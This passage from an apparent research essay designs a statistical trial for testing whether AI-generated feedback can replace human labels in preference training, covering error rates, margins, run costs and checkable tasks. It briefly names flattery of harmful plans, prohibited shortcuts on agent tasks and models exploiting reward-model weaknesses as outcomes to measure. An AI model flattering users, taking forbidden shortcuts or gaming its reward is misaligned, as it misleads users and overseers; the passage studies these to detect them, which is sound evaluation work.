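But the correction saves little human work when people and the AI judge disagree on 30% of comparisons. The corrected figure above then has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the 1,000 human ratings alone. A refined version, which gives the AI scores less weight when they are less accurate, reduces the standard error to about 1.5, the same as 1,200 human ratings without an AI judge. For preferences, paying for the other 200 ratings is simpler.

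AI grading is more useful for rare harms, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers per arm to find a few dozen bad ones. An AI judge unrelated to the one that supplied the labels can flag suspicious answers for people to check. But the judge may catch harm more reliably in one arm than in the other. If it catches 90% of harmful answers from human-feedback models but only 60% from AI-feedback models, the two arms will look the same when the AI-feedback arm produces 50% more harmful answers. Researchers should measure the catch rate separately for each arm, by mixing in answers from that arm that people have already judged harmful.

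### What AI feedback has to pass

The trial first has to show that it can detect a difference. Human feedback must beat the baseline, and the raters and auditors must notice the deliberately damaged models. The lower end of the interval for human feedback's win rate over the baseline must also be above 65%, so that a three-point margin preserves at least 80% of human feedback's effect. AI feedback must beat the baseline too, since EMA's draft makes absolute efficacy a precondition for relative efficacy.

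AI feedback then faces four primary tests, and has to pass them all:

- **Preference:** the interval for its win rate against human feedback lies above 47%.
- **Severe harm:** the interval for its rate of harmful answers lies below twice the human-feedback rate.
- **Flattery:** it endorses significantly fewer harmful plans than both human feedback and the baseline, because merely matching human feedback may be too low a standard.
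- **Cheating:** its rate of prohibited shortcuts on agent tasks is less than one percentage point above the human-feedback rate.

The limit on severe harm is lenient. A panel of users might reasonably decide that even a 10% increase is too much. If so, the developer should admit that a trial of this size can't show non-inferiority on harm.

Requiring AI feedback to pass on every outcome keeps the error rate down without statistical adjustment. If AI feedback is unacceptably worse on even one outcome, it can succeed only by passing that test by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If passing one test out of four were enough, AI feedback that was unacceptably worse on all four could succeed nearly 10% of the time.

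Requiring a model to pass every test makes good models fail more often. With four independent tests at 90% power, a model that should pass all of them does so only 66% of the time. Raising that overall figure to 90% requires about 97% power on each test. The preference test then needs 22 pairs of models instead of 16, and its interval should be about ±1.5 points. The harm test needs about 65,000 prompts per arm, or roughly 3,000 per model, even assuming that harm rates vary little from run to run.

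Before training begins, the developer registers the margins, the failure rule, the number of runs and the main analysis with an outside body. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, for example, registered a target for how often their model would follow an instruction to think in English. Training raised the rate by 9.1 points, and they reported the gain as real but short of the target.

The trial also has registered thresholds for results in separate groups of users and for effects over several weeks. Missing one of these thresholds narrows the claim. If AI feedback falls short with Spanish speakers, for example, the developer can't claim that it can replace human feedback for them.

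### Results and the claims they permit

The table gives invented intervals for the AI-feedback models' win rate against the human-feedback models. In every row after the first, human feedback clearly beats the baseline and the trial passes its other checks.

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Human feedback beats the baseline only 55% of the time | None about replacement, but the developer should ask whether it needs preference labels for these tasks at all |
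| AI feedback beats the baseline; preference 45.2–48.2% | AI feedback works, but its loss may be unacceptable |
| AI feedback beats the baseline; preference 43.0–46.0% | AI feedback works, but is unacceptably worse than human feedback |
| Preference 48.4–51.4%; harm between 0.6 and 2.3 times the human-feedback rate; other tests passed | Non-inferior on preference only; a mixture that keeps human labels for dangerous prompts would need its own trial |
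| All four tests passed; preference 48.4–51.4% | AI labels can replace human labels for this model, judge, set of tasks and training method, with any losses smaller than the registered margins |
| All four tests passed; preference 47.3–49.7% | The same, but the developer must add that users slightly prefer human feedback |
| All four tests passed; preference 51.2–54.2% | The same, and users prefer AI feedback |
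| All four tests passed, but AI-feedback runs needed many more restarts | The same, but only for developers who check for failed runs and restart them |

### The cost of repeated runs

No developer will train its flagship model 44 times for a trial. Every run can start from the same baseline, so the expensive pretraining happens only once, but repeating the preference stage 44 times still costs too much for a very large model. The 440,000 human labels are a smaller obstacle and would cost between $440,000 and $4.4 million at Lambert's prices.

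That is why the trial uses a 30-billion-parameter model. There is some evidence that comparisons carry over between sizes. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared three ways of filtering training problems for reinforcement learning on code, with three seeds each, and they ranked in the same order at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the smaller one. But the Greek experiment found far more variation in a model of similar size to the larger one, so we can't assume that large models are stable.

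Developers could run the full trial at two or three model sizes and look for a trend. Suppose AI feedback falls behind human feedback by 0.5 points at 3 billion parameters, 1 point at 10 billion and 1.5 points at 30 billion. It might pass at all three sizes, but if the trend continued, it would be 2.5 points behind at 300 billion and would reach the three-point margin at some larger size.

The developer should then train one pair at full size. With 3,000 comparisons and a σ of 3 taken from the smaller models, the interval would be about ±6 points, so this pair could reveal a large shortfall but could not confirm non-inferiority within a three-point margin. Some faults may also appear only in the largest models, which are better at finding weaknesses in a reward model. The developer should therefore state that any claim about the full-size model is partly an extrapolation. Such a claim would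 still be much better supported than one based on a single pair of small models, as in the existing evidence.

### Tasks that people can't judge

The other objection is that human feedback is the wrong standard for work that people can't evaluate. If annotators can't tell whether a long proof is valid or a large program is secure, their labels will be close to random. AI feedback could easily match human feedback on such work and still be useless.

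The objection is right, and a non-inferiority test is unsuitable for those tasks. But some difficult tasks have answers a computer can check, such as proofs in a formal language and programs with thorough hidden tests. Researchers can have people and the AI judge label pairs of answers without access to the checker, train models on each set of labels, and use the checker only to grade the finished models.

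The trial should then test for superiority, meaning that AI feedback has to lead to significantly more solved problems than both human feedback and the baseline. If the true rates were 60% for AI feedback and 55% for human feedback, this would take about 2,050 problems per arm, plus enough runs to account for variation between runs. Unlike human graders, a checker isn't affected by boredom or a preference for confident prose. The human annotators should have the tools they would normally use, including AI assistance if that is the developer's real alternative. The developer would then have to describe the result as a comparison between AI feedback and AI-assisted human feedback.

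Success on checkable tasks is only indirect evidence about tasks that can't be checked. An AI judge that recognizes valid proofs may have no special ability to recognize good long-term policy advice, which no checker can verify and whose consequences take years to appear. A developer can partly test this by choosing tasks whose answers become known later, such as forecasts, and measuring whether the judge's advantage over human judges persists as the tasks become less like proofs. If the advantage shrinks steadily, the developer has little reason to expect one on tasks nobody can check.
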